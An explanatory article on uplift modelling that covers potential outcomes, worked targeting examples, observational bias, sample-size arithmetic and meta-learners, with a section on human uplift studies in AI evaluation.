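# Uplift modelling: estimating what a treatment changes for each person, and measuring how much AI raises human performance

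## What uplift is, and why predicting outcomes does not reveal it

Uplift modelling is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much an action changes what people do, and which people it changes most. The action might be a letter from a bank, a drug, or a text message reminding a student to file a form. Direct marketers developed the methods from the late 1990s, because they could afford to contact only part of a customer list and wanted to know whom the contact would sway. Economists and medical researchers study the same quantity, usually calling it heterogeneous treatment effects. More recently, people who test AI systems have begun using "uplift" to mean how much access to an AI model changes human performance.

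Predicting an outcome does not measure uplift. A bank may predict quite accurately which customers will take out a loan next month without knowing whether a letter would make any of them more likely to do so. The customers it ranks highest may be those who would borrow without a letter.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Statisticians define the effect of an action by imagining two results for the same person. The action is the *treatment*, and what it is compared with (no letter, a placebo, the usual reminder) is the *control*. A person's *potential outcomes* are Y(1), the result they would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the result they would have with the control. For a letter sent to customers, let Y be 1 if the customer buys and 0 if not. A customer with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 buys only because of the letter, so its effect on that customer is Y(1) − Y(0) = 1.

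Nobody can do that subtraction for a real person. The customer either gets the letter or does not, so one of the two numbers is always missing. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Sending the letter in March and withholding it in April does not solve it, because by April the customer has already read the March letter.

An experiment can still estimate the *average treatment effect*, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a whole population. If chance alone decides who gets the letter, the difference between the two groups' average results estimates this effect. *Generating Incremental Sales* (2007), a white paper from Nicholas Radcliffe's consultancy Stochastic Solutions, describes a typical mailing in which 1.7% of treated customers and 1.3% of control customers buy, an effect of 0.4 percentage points.

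That figure covers everybody at once. To find out whether the letter works better on some customers than on others, take the same average among people who share certain characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for what the company knew about people before the treatment, such as age or past purchases, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". τ(x) is called the *conditional average treatment effect* in textbooks and the *uplift* in uplift modelling. An uplift model is a statistical model that predicts τ(x) from a person's characteristics.

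τ(x) is still an average, taken over a narrower group, although people in the trade often talk about it as each customer's own effect. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) explains this using students who did or did not get reminders about financial aid. A researcher cannot compare a student with herself, but can compare similar students who were randomly assigned to different groups. Suppose such a comparison gives an uplift of 10 points for customers in their thirties with a savings account. The letter may win over one such customer in ten and have no effect on the other nine, or it may make all of them slightly more likely to buy. The purchase rates would look the same in both cases. If the company then learns which of these customers rent their homes, the 10 points may split into 20 for renters and 0 for owners. The original figure would still be correct as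 the average for renters and owners together.

### Four types of customer

When the outcome is yes or no, marketers divide customers into four types, according to whether they would buy with the letter and whether they would buy without it.

| | Buys if treated | Does not buy if treated |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not buy if untreated** | Persuadable | Lost cause |
| **Buys if untreated** | Sure thing | Sleeping dog |

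Money spent on anyone but the persuadables is wasted, and spending it on sleeping dogs also does harm, because the contact itself puts them off. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007) gives an example from customer retention, in which mobile phone customers are unhappy with their service but too lethargic to leave. A friendly call from the operator reminds them that they are unhappy, and sometimes also that their contract is about to end.

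No company can sort its customers into these four types with certainty, because each customer's observed behaviour fits two of them. A customer who got the letter and bought may be a persuadable or a sure thing, and one who bought without getting the letter may be a sure thing or a sleeping dog. The company would need the missing potential outcome to tell which. Stochastic Solutions therefore offers a "soft" version of the scheme, in which each customer has one probability of buying with the treatment and another without it, and the four types become regions of a chart. The boundaries between the regions are a matter of choice.

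### A worked example

A hypothetical company tested a letter on four equal groups of customers. In each group, 1,000 people received the letter and 1,000 did not.

| Group | Response without letter | Response with letter | Uplift (points) | Extra responses per 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 41% | +1 | +10 |
| B | 5% | 15% | +10 | +100 |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 30% | 24% | −6 | −60 |
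| All four | 19.25% | 20.5% | +1.25 | +12.5 |

The average effect is 1.25 points, so the letter works slightly. Suppose the company wants to repeat the campaign on 1,000 new customers from each group and can afford 2,000 letters.

The traditional approach is to fit a *response model*, which predicts the outcome itself among people who got the treatment. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (2011), write the contrast in two lines. With O for the outcome, T for the treated group and C for the control group, a response model fits

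P(O = 1 | x; T)

and an uplift model fits

P(O = 1 | x; T) − P(O = 1 | x; C).

The first formula does not use the control group. A response model ranks the groups by the "with letter" column, so A comes first at 41% and D next at 24%. The company writes to those two groups and gets 650 responses from 2,000 letters, a rate of 32.5%, which will look good in the campaign report. If it had sent nothing, the same people would have produced 700 responses, so the campaign lost 50 responses and the money spent on postage.

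Ranking by uplift puts B first and A next. Letters to those 2,000 people bring in 560 responses, fewer than the previous list did. Without letters they would have produced only 450, so the gain is 110. B accounts for 100 of that, and A is worth including only if its ten extra responses pay for a thousand letters. Writing to all four groups would gain only 50 responses and double the postage. A manager who compared the two lists by raw responses would choose the previous one, even though its letters reduced the number of responses.

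The same table shows that even a perfect experiment reveals little about the mix of types in a group. Group A's rates of 40% and 41% would result if 1% of its members were persuadable, 40% were sure things, and none were sleeping dogs. They would also result if 41% were persuadable, 40% were sleeping dogs, and none were sure things. Both mixtures give an uplift of one point, and testing more customers would not help to tell them apart. Leaving sampling error aside, the rates do show that at least 10% of B must be persuadable and at least 6% of D must be sleeping dogs.

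### Does it happen outside examples?

I built-to-order numbers can make any method look foolish, so it matters that real campaigns have gone the same way.

Stochastic Solutions describes a North American bank that first mailed an offer to about a tenth of its customers without any targeting. Around 1.1% of those mailed bought the product, compared with around 0.9% of the control group. That small difference was enough for the mailing to pay for itself several times over, because a letter cost about 50 cents and a sale was worth over $1,000. For the next run, the bank wrote to the 30% of customers whom a response model ranked highest. This time the letters produced no extra sales, because the model had picked people who were going to buy anyway. Those who got a letter bought at a very slightly lower rate than the control group, a difference well within chance. Radcliffe and Surry, describing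 what appears to be the same campaign, name the bank as US Bank and add that an uplift model later identified a different 30% who accounted for 90% of the extra sales that mailing everyone would have produced.

These figures come from people who sell uplift modelling, and the white paper states that its numbers were altered slightly for commercial reasons. The figures show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

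The evidence for sleeping dogs varies in quality. In one retention campaign that Stochastic Solutions analysed, 10% of a million treated mobile customers left, against 9% of 100,000 controls. The groups were too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference. Belbahri, Murua and colleagues (2019), in *Qini-Based Uplift Regression*, studied a home insurer whose advisers telephoned customers shortly before renewal. The renewal rate was 96.50% among customers who were called and 96.90% among those who were not. The paper reports some evidence of a slightly negative effect, but only 2,325 of the 20,997 policies were in the control group and the gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. The better reason for fitting an uplift model there is that an average effect near zero can result from gains among some customers and losses among others.

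Athey and colleagues provide a more independent test. They analysed an experiment on more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Some students received texts and emails urging them to renew their application for federal financial aid by a June deadline, while the others got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Students with middling chances of filing responded best. If staff had time to remind only half the students, the humane guess would be to choose those least likely to file on their own, but that policy did very badly. The researchers estimate that, in one year of the experiment, reminding a well-chosen half would have delivered around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

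Part of the reason may be arithmetic. The simplest model that worked well in the study assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 60%, one with a 5% chance rises to about 7%, and one with a 95% chance rises to about 97%. So a reminder that multiplies everyone's odds equally still adds the most percentage points for people in the middle. This pattern doesn't always hold, though. In the invented example above, B has a low starting rate and by far the largest uplift.

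*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues that predicted outcomes can still be the better guide to whom to treat, because the choice requires only a good ranking and outcomes are often much easier to predict than effects. An uplift estimate is a difference between two noisy quantities. With limited data it can be so erratic that a steadier ranking by predicted outcome leads to fewer mistakes, provided that people with high outcomes also tend to have large effects. In the paper's example, which uses data released by the advertising company Criteo, the features that predicted a conversion also predicted the effect of the online advertisement. The paper concedes that ranking by predicted outcome has failed in customer retention, where negative effects matter. Athey and colleagues found that their purely data-driven estimates of τ(x) were noisy, and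 that hybrids that also used each student's predicted chance of filing did substantially better.

Nobody can establish from outcome predictions alone that they are a safe shortcut for finding large treatment effects. The shortcut depends on people with high outcomes also tending to have large effects, and learning whether they do requires a control group.

### Where the field came from

The notation for potential outcomes is much older than its use in marketing. Jerzy Neyman introduced it in 1923, in work on agricultural experiments. In 1974, Donald Rubin extended the idea into a general account of cause and effect that also covers studies without random assignment.

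Radcliffe and Surry date their interest in the problem to around 1996, when they were consulting and writing software for marketing analysts. The targeting models of the day described who had bought, or who had bought after receiving a mailing, and they saw that neither kind identified the people whom a mailing influenced most. They published a method in 1999 under the name "differential response". A Microsoft group followed in 2000 with a method for targeting mail that advertised MSN. Behram Hansotia and Brad Rukstales called their version incremental value modelling, and Victor Lo, who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, published "true lift" modelling in 2002. Others wrote of net lift or net response. Because the names differed, groups working on the same problem could easily miss each other's papers. Radcliffe's 2007 paper on control groups set out the Qini curve, which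 is still a common way to check such a model.

Researchers in medicine and econometrics came to the problem separately. By 2009 biostatisticians were using trial data to choose treatments for particular kinds of patient. Economists and political scientists developed several machine-learning methods for estimating effects that vary between people, including those of Kosuke Imai and Marc Ratkovic in 2013 and of Stefan Wager and Susan Athey in 2018. The old marketing debate over whom to target also arises in these fields. Athey and colleagues cite a 2023 study of high blood pressure that compares treating the patients at highest risk with treating those who stand to benefit most. They add that until recently there was little evidence on how the two approaches compare in practice. An early exception was Eva Ascarza's 2018 finding that retention offers aimed at the customers most likely to leave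 did considerably worse than offers aimed by estimated effect.

### "Uplift" in AI evaluation

When AI evaluators measure uplift, the treatment is access to an AI model and the outcome is how well people perform a task. A *human uplift study* typically gives one group of participants a model, withholds it from another, and compares the results. The task may be ordinary work, or it may be a step towards making a chemical or biological weapon, when evaluators want to know how much the model would help someone who intends harm.

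Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes common standards for such studies, found four different usages. RAND, the American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied uplift studies to the harm that bad actors could do. Anthropic has a similar focus on weapons but does not define the method. OpenAI seldom used the term, and then only for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

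The glossary in the same guidelines treats the marketing sense of "uplift" as unrelated to the AI sense. That seems a fair description of the two communities, but both senses rely on the same subtraction. In the AI case, Y(1) is what a person achieves with the model and Y(0) is what that person would have achieved without it. The main practical difference is which average researchers estimate. A marketer with a million customers can try to estimate τ(x) for many kinds of customer. Most AI studies have far fewer participants and report one average effect for the whole group, so their headline figure corresponds to the 1.25 points in the example, not the 10 points for group B.

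The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main term on the grounds that it presupposes an improvement. Access to a model may help people, make no difference or make them perform worse, and researchers who set out to measure "uplift" may design and report their studies as though help were the normal result. The concern has some merit, since not every study has found a clear improvement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 participants found at most a mild effect, which was not statistically significant, and a small Anthropic laboratory study in 2025 found no evidence of any. By contrast, a 2026 study of 57 novices working on computer-based tasks found that AI access multiplied their accuracy by about four. The word causes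 less trouble in marketing, where uplift can be negative as well as positive.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is not defined well enough to measure. It suggests starting with a story about a particular actor, with motives and resources, and asking what AI would change for that person. Much of the difficulty is in defining the potential outcome Y(0), the person's result without AI. A person "without AI" might have a library, a search engine or last year's chatbot, and the same model gives a different uplift over each of these.

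## Collecting data that can show an effect

Once researchers have defined the control condition, they have to estimate the missing Y(0) of treated people from other people. The estimate depends on how alike the two groups are.

### What random assignment does

Write W = 1 for a person who got the treatment and W = 0 for one who did not. The gap between the two groups' average results has two parts:

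E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1] + (E[Y(0) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0])

The first term on the right is the average effect on those who got the treatment. The bracket is a selection effect, the amount by which the groups' average outcomes would have differed if nobody had got it. If a bank writes to the customers who are most likely to buy, the bracket is large. If the bank flips a coin to decide who gets the letter, the bracket is zero on average, because the coin flip is unrelated to anything about the customer, including both what the bank has on file, such as age and past purchases, and what it never recorded, such as whether the customer's boiler broke last week. The bracket is also zero on average among customers who share the same characteristics x, so the difference in average outcomes between treated and control customers with those characteristics estimates τ(x).

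Chance can still leave one group a little older or richer than the other. These differences shrink as the groups grow, and the standard error allows for them.

### What has to be true

Reading the gap as an effect requires four assumptions.

No unrecorded factor must influence both who gets the treatment and how they would fare with or without it. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness and write it (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ W | X, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics X, treatment W is independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). Data from outside an experiment cannot confirm this, because the check would require the outcome each person would have had under the other condition.

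Every kind of person must also have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being. The propensity, e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x), must satisfy 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x. If a bank sends a letter to every customer with large savings, it can't compare them with similar customers who didn't get one.

Assigning treatment by coin toss meets both of those conditions, but the analysis also makes two assumptions that randomization does not guarantee. The first is that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If a husband is in the control group and his wife gets the letter, he may read it and buy, and the measured effect will be too small. The second is that the treatment is the same for everyone. If some envelopes offer 10% off and others 20%, the trial measures an average effect over two letters, and the company may later print only one of them. These two assumptions are harder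 to satisfy when the treatment is access to an AI model, which people can share and developers can update.

### Data that nobody randomised

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* is blunt about current practice: most firms either do not or cannot measure their advertising by experiment.

The 2019 paper adds that firms often set their advertising budgets based on the demand they expect. A toy shop that advertises most in December will sell more when it advertises more, even if the ads have no effect.

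The usual remedy is to compare treated and untreated people who are otherwise similar. Suppose a shop has 1,000 frequent and 1,000 occasional customers, and posts a letter to 800 of the frequent ones but only 200 of the occasional ones. Without a letter, 30% of frequent and 10% of occasional customers would buy, and the letter raises both rates by two percentage points. Of the 1,000 people who get the letter, 280 buy, compared with 140 of the 1,000 who don't, so the letter appears to add 14 points instead of two.

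*Propensity weighting* counts each person in inverse proportion to the chance of ending up in the condition they were in:

estimated effect = average of [ W·Y / e(X) − (1 − W)·Y / (1 − e(X)) ]

Frequent customers had a propensity of 0.8, so each one with a letter counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people, and each occasional customer with a letter counts as five. The 256 and 24 purchases in those groups become 320 and 120, or 22% of all 2,000 customers. The same calculation for people without letters gives 300 and 100, or 20%. The difference is two points, which is the correct effect.

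Analysts can also match each treated person with untreated people of similar propensity, or fit an outcome model to fill in the missing Y(0). Doubly robust methods combine a propensity model with an outcome model, and with enough data they give the right answer if either model is correct.

All of these methods correct only for recorded characteristics. If the shop's staff had also favoured customers who had phoned to ask about the product, and nobody had logged the calls, the weights would not remove the resulting bias. Propensities near 0 or 1 also make the estimate unstable. A treated person with a propensity of 0.01 counts as a hundred people, so one purchase can swing the result. Analysts often drop such cases, but then the estimate no longer covers everyone. Better targeting software makes these extreme propensities more common, because it leaves less to chance in who gets the treatment.

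### Checking the adjustments against experiments

Advertising allows an unusually direct test of these methods, because researchers can set aside an experiment's control group and check whether adjustment recovers the experiment's result. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this with 15 Facebook campaigns from 2015.

Facebook had randomly split each campaign's audience into a test group, who could see the ads, and a control group, who could not. Whenever the campaign's ad won the auction for a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up ad instead, which is what that user would have seen without the campaign. Many people in the test group never saw the campaign's ad. Some didn't log in, and Facebook's delivery system was more likely to show the ad to users with a high predicted chance of buying. The researchers discarded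 the control group and compared exposed with unexposed people inside the test group, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do.

In an experiment on one retailer's campaign, with 25.5 million users, the ads raised purchases among people who saw them by 73%. (This is a relative increase, or *lift*, not a change in percentage points.) Comparing exposed and unexposed people directly gave a lift of 316%, and matching them on age and gender reduced this to 222%. With the richest data, most methods came fairly close to the experimental result, with estimates between 74% and 100%.

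Another campaign had a true lift of about 2.4%. The raw comparison gave 4,074%, and the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group saw an ad, and the researchers suspect that this allowed the delivery system to be highly selective in targeting likely buyers. In a third campaign, nearly every method underestimated the lift, putting it between −6% and −14% when the experiment gave 2.4%. In half the campaigns that tracked purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

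Matching removed nearly all the measured differences between exposed and unexposed people, yet large errors remained. Gordon and colleagues calculated how strong a missing variable would have to be to account for these errors. For the 73% campaign, a variable about as informative as census data on the user's neighbourhood would have been enough. For the 2.4% campaign, which had the enormous overestimates, the missing variable would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the variables they had combined.

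Fifteen hand-picked campaigns might have been unrepresentative, so Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise on 663 randomised comparisons chosen to represent large Facebook experiments in the United States. The median comparison had about 7.4 million users. The researchers had more than 5,000 characteristics per user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond. One method sorted users into 100 bands by their estimated probability of seeing the ad, then compared exposed with unexposed people inside each band. The other, double machine learning, combined a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys, and applied each model only to people it had not been fitted on.

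| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The median error of double machine learning across campaigns was 115, 103 and 57 percentage points of lift for the three kinds of outcome. Adjustment beat the raw comparison about four times in five, but it was still a poor basis for deciding whether a campaign had paid for itself.

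The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook's system chooses people anew at every auction, using information that the company doesn't keep for later analysis. Adjustment may work better in other fields. The 2018 paper cites work in which modern methods reproduced the results of a well-known job-training experiment. Adjustment is more believable where treatment is assigned by a few written rules and the analyst has all the information those rules use.

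These studies estimated averages, but an uplift model needs τ(x), which is harder to estimate. There is no reason to expect the selection effect to be the same size for every customer, and if it varies, it can change how the model ranks them. The bias will tend to be largest where targeting is strongest, so the model may mistake customers the old system favoured for those the old system persuaded.

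### Small effects in noisy data

Randomisation removes the selection effect but not the noise. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments, most of them reaching millions of customers, with large American retailers and financial firms. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser often cannot tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

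Their working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), shows why with a typical retail campaign. It costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is profit, a 25% return requires the ads to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales over the period are $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The share of the variation in sales that the ads explain is

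R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054

With two million people split evenly, the expected effect is 3.3 standard errors, which is large enough to detect reliably. With 200,000 people, it is about one standard error, and the experiment would fail to detect this healthy campaign's effect 74% of the time.

The same figure implies that non-randomised estimates are unreliable, since a hidden cause that explains even a few millionths of the variation in sales would outweigh the ad's effect. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They write that if the people it reaches are 10% likelier to buy anyway, the selection effect is 600 times the ad's own effect. That multiple is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which would take a lot of targeting. If it means a relative difference of 10% and the purchase rate is 5%, the multiple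 is 30, which is still far too large for a non-randomised estimate to be useful.

### How many people a trial needs

Analysts can do this arithmetic before a trial starts. Bokelmann and Lessmann (2024), in *Heteroscedasticity-Aware Stratified Sampling to Improve Uplift Modeling*, give the variance of the difference between two group averages as

(1/N) × ( Var[Y | W = 1] / p + Var[Y | W = 0] / (1 − p) )

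where N is the total number of people and p the share who get the treatment. A yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate q has variance q(1 − q). For two equal groups of n people with rates p₁ and p₀, the number needed in each group follows:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power, meaning that an estimate will be significant 80% of the time if the real effect is the stated size.

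The average effect in the earlier letter example was the difference between 19.25% and 20.5%. The two variances are 0.1554 and 0.1630, and the squared difference is 0.0125² = 0.00015625, so n = 7.84 × 0.3184 / 0.00015625, or about 16,000 people per group. The imaginary company had 4,000 per group, so it would have detected this effect less than 30% of the time. Large effects need far fewer people. Detecting Group B's jump from 5% to 15% takes only about 140 in each condition.

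The formula squares the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Uneven groups also require a larger sample. In the median experiment in *Close Enough?*, only 10% of users were controls, which suits an advertiser who wants to reach many people. With that split, detecting the 1.25-point effect would take about 87,000 people in total instead of 32,000.

### Why differences between subgroups need more

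An uplift model has to establish that the treatment works better on some people than on others, which takes far more data than showing that it works at all. Let s be the standard error of the overall effect, and divide the sample into two equal subgroups, say renters and owners, with similarly noisy outcomes. Each subgroup has half the people, so the variance of its estimated effect is 2s². The two estimates are independent, and the variance of the difference between them is the sum:

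2s² + 2s² = 4s²

The standard error of the difference is therefore 2s, twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times. If the letter's average effect is 1.25 points, finding a 1.25-point gap between renters and owners takes about 64,000 people in each condition. Finding a gap of 0.625 points takes about 256,000 in each condition, or more than half a million people altogether.

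Finer divisions make the comparison less precise. Comparing the top tenth of customers with the bottom tenth gives a standard error of √20 × s, about 4.5 times that of the overall effect, so detecting a gap the size of the average effect takes twenty times the sample. Uplift modelling is practical mainly where the gaps between groups are much bigger than the average effect, as they are between groups A and B in the example.

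Checking whether the effect is significant in each subgroup separately is no substitute for the calculation, because it doesn't test whether the effects differ. Suppose the estimates are 2 points for renters and 1 point for owners, each with a standard error of 0.9. The renters' effect is significant and the owners' is not, but the difference between them is 1 point with a standard error of about 1.3, which could easily be chance.

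Analysts can avoid some of the cost by using past purchases to explain part of the variation in outcomes, as Lewis and Rao did. Bokelmann and Lessmann propose making the estimate more precise by including extra customers whose outcomes vary more, then weighting the results back to each group's true share of the population. A customer with a 20% chance of buying has an outcome variance of 0.16, against about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance. The classical rule is to sample in proportion to the standard deviation, which here means sampling the 20% customers at about four times the rate of the 1% customers. The method requires earlier data on untreated people to predict who is likely to buy, and it suits outcomes that are rare overall.

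## Estimating uplift with ordinary prediction models

With four groups of customers, a company can estimate uplift by subtracting one response rate from another. But real customer files record dozens of characteristics, and few customers match on all of them, so the company needs a model to estimate uplift. Prediction software learns from examples that include the right answer, which here would be Y(1) − Y(0), but no customer file records that difference.

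Analysts work around the missing column by splitting the problem into prediction tasks with known answers. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) call this kind of procedure a meta-learner in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. A meta-learner specifies what to predict and how to combine the predictions, and the analyst can use any prediction method for each step, from linear regression to a neural network.

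Most of the recipes start from μ₁(x), the average outcome among treated people with characteristics x, and μ₀(x), the same average among controls. In group B of the letter example, these are 15% and 5%. Under the assumptions already described, τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). A hat, as in μ̂₁(x), marks an estimate.

### One model, with treatment as an input

The S-learner ("S" for single) uses one model for everybody. Treatment W goes in as one more column, next to age and past purchases. The analyst then predicts each customer's outcome twice, once with W set to 1 and once with W set to 0, and subtracts:

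τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

Pooling the two groups helps the model learn what they have in common, for instance that frequent customers buy more. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) points out that the pooled model's two predictions also share the same noise, which can make their difference steadier. If the model overrates customers in their thirties by three points in both conditions, subtracting one prediction from the other removes the error.

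The choice of model affects how much the estimated uplift can vary between customers. A plain linear regression, Y = a + bX + cW, gives every customer the same uplift, c. To let uplift vary, the analyst has to add products of W and the other columns, or use a method that finds such combinations automatically. A logistic regression without products, the simple model that did well on the student reminders, lets uplift vary only with the starting rate.

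When this approach fails, it usually shrinks the estimated effect towards zero or removes it entirely. A letter usually affects purchases far less than a customer's habits do, and many prediction methods guard against overfitting by dropping weak inputs. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, sets some coefficients to exactly zero. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, may rarely split on W. If the model never uses W, its two predictions for each person are identical, so the estimated uplift is zero for everyone.

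Künzel and colleagues saw something similar in a Miami trial where canvassers held ten-minute doorstep conversations to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Among the 501 people in the final sample, the conversations raised tolerance by 0.22 on the researchers' scale, about three standard errors from zero. An S-learner built on random forests estimated a much lower average effect, and almost none of its estimates differed significantly from zero. Earlier survey answers explained about 77% of the variation in later attitudes among the controls, so the trees mostly split on those answers rather than on the treatment.

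The same shrinkage helps when the treatment does nothing for most people. Künzel and colleagues found in simulations that the S-learner did well when the true effect was zero in many places.

### Two models, one for each group

The T-learner ("T" for two) cannot lose the treatment in this way. The analyst fits μ̂₁ to treated people only and μ̂₀ to controls only, then subtracts:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

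This method is easy to explain and often serves as the baseline in uplift studies, as *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2016) notes. It suits large samples, and cases where outcomes follow quite different patterns with and without the treatment, because pooling the two groups' data then helps little.

Subtracting one model's prediction from another's does not cancel the errors of the two separate models. If each prediction has a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, while the uplift may be only 1 point. Each model is also fitted to predict the outcome rather than the uplift. *Uplift modeling for clinical trial data* (Jaśkowski and Jaroszewicz, 2012) warns that when uplift follows a different pattern from the outcome, the two models can miss the weaker uplift signal altogether.

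Worse, subtracting one sensible model from another can produce a difference in effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that a letter has no effect on sales, and that renters are 10 percentage points more likely to buy than owners. A company fits one lasso to 20,000 customers who didn't get the letter and another to 1,000 who did. The penalty typically shrinks estimates more in the smaller sample, so the control model might estimate the renters' advantage at 9 points and the treated model at 5. Subtracting the first estimate from the second makes the letter appear to work 4 points worse on renters than on owners. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe how a penalty that pulls each model towards zero separately can push their difference away from zero.

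The same thing can happen with flexible curves. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulated 1,000 people whose outcomes followed one jagged curve, identical with and without treatment. In one half of the range 10% of people got the treatment, and in the other half 90% did. The treated model was too smooth where treated people were scarce, and the control model was too rough where controls were scarce. The difference between their predictions was bumpy, although the true effect was zero everywhere.

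### Filling in the missing outcome

Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner mainly for trials whose treatment and control groups differ greatly in size. It starts with the T-learner's two models but does more than subtract one model's predictions from the other's.

1. Fit μ̂₁ to the treated group and μ̂₀ to the control group.
2. Impute an effect for every person. For a treated person it is D = Y − μ̂₀(X), the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome without treatment. For a control it is D = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
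3. Fit one model to the imputed effects of treated people, giving τ̂₁(x), and another to those of controls, giving τ̂₀(x).
4. Take a weighted average, usually with the propensity as the weight:

τ̂(x) = e(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − e(x)) τ̂₁(x)

In group B, a treated customer who buys has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and one who doesn't buy has −0.05. Since 15% of treated customers buy, the average is 0.15 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.10, which is the correct uplift.

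When few people get the treatment, e(x) is small and nearly all the weight goes to τ̂₁, even though it is fitted to only those few people. This makes sense because each of their imputed effects combines an observed outcome under treatment with a prediction from a model fitted to the large control group. That prediction is likely to be accurate. There are many more imputed effects for controls, but they all depend on μ̂₁, which is fitted to only the few treated people.

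Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated people, a large control group and a true effect of 1 for everyone. A cautious analyst would fit only a straight line to the ten treated outcomes, but the control group is large enough to reveal a curve with jumps. A T-learner subtracts the control curve from the treated line, so its estimated effect also has jumps. An X-learner subtracts the control curve from each treated person's outcome and fits a simple line to the differences. That line lies close to 1, because ten people can be enough to estimate a simple effect even when they are too few to show how outcomes vary.

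Their larger example is a voting experiment in Michigan, with 191,243 controls and 38,218 people who received a mailing that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records. The mailing raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. About one person in six got it, so the X-learner gives a weight of roughly 0.83 to the estimate from the treated group. The S-, T- and X-learners produced very similar results on the full data. When the researchers simulated smaller samples from the experiment, the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least.

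Errors in the X-learner's first step still affect its final estimate. If μ̂₁ is one point too high and μ̂₀ is one point too low, both sets of imputed effects are one point too high, and so is the final estimate. The T-learner's estimate would be two points too high. The X-learner also doesn't always perform better when the groups differ in size. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) used 14 million Criteo records, of which 85% were treated, and found that the S-learner ranked customers slightly better than the X-learner.

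### Changing the outcome

For yes-or-no outcomes there is a shortcut that needs only one ordinary classifier. Jaśkowski and Jaroszewicz define a new label Z, which is 1 for treated people who respond and for untreated people who do not respond, and 0 for everyone else. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, then

P(Z = 1 | x) = ½ μ₁(x) + ½ (1 − μ₀(x))

and rearranging gives

τ(x) = 2P(Z = 1 | x) − 1

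For group B, P(Z = 1) is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.55, so the uplift is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. For group D, where the letter puts people off, the probability is 0.47 and the uplift is −0.06. The analyst can model Z with any software that predicts probabilities. A linear model of Z has a single set of coefficients, which show directly how each characteristic relates to uplift.

This *class transformation* depends heavily on the even split. If 80% of group B had received the letter, P(Z = 1) would be 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.31, and the formula would give an uplift of −38 points. Jaśkowski and Jaroszewicz recommend reweighting or resampling the data so that the treatment and control groups count equally.

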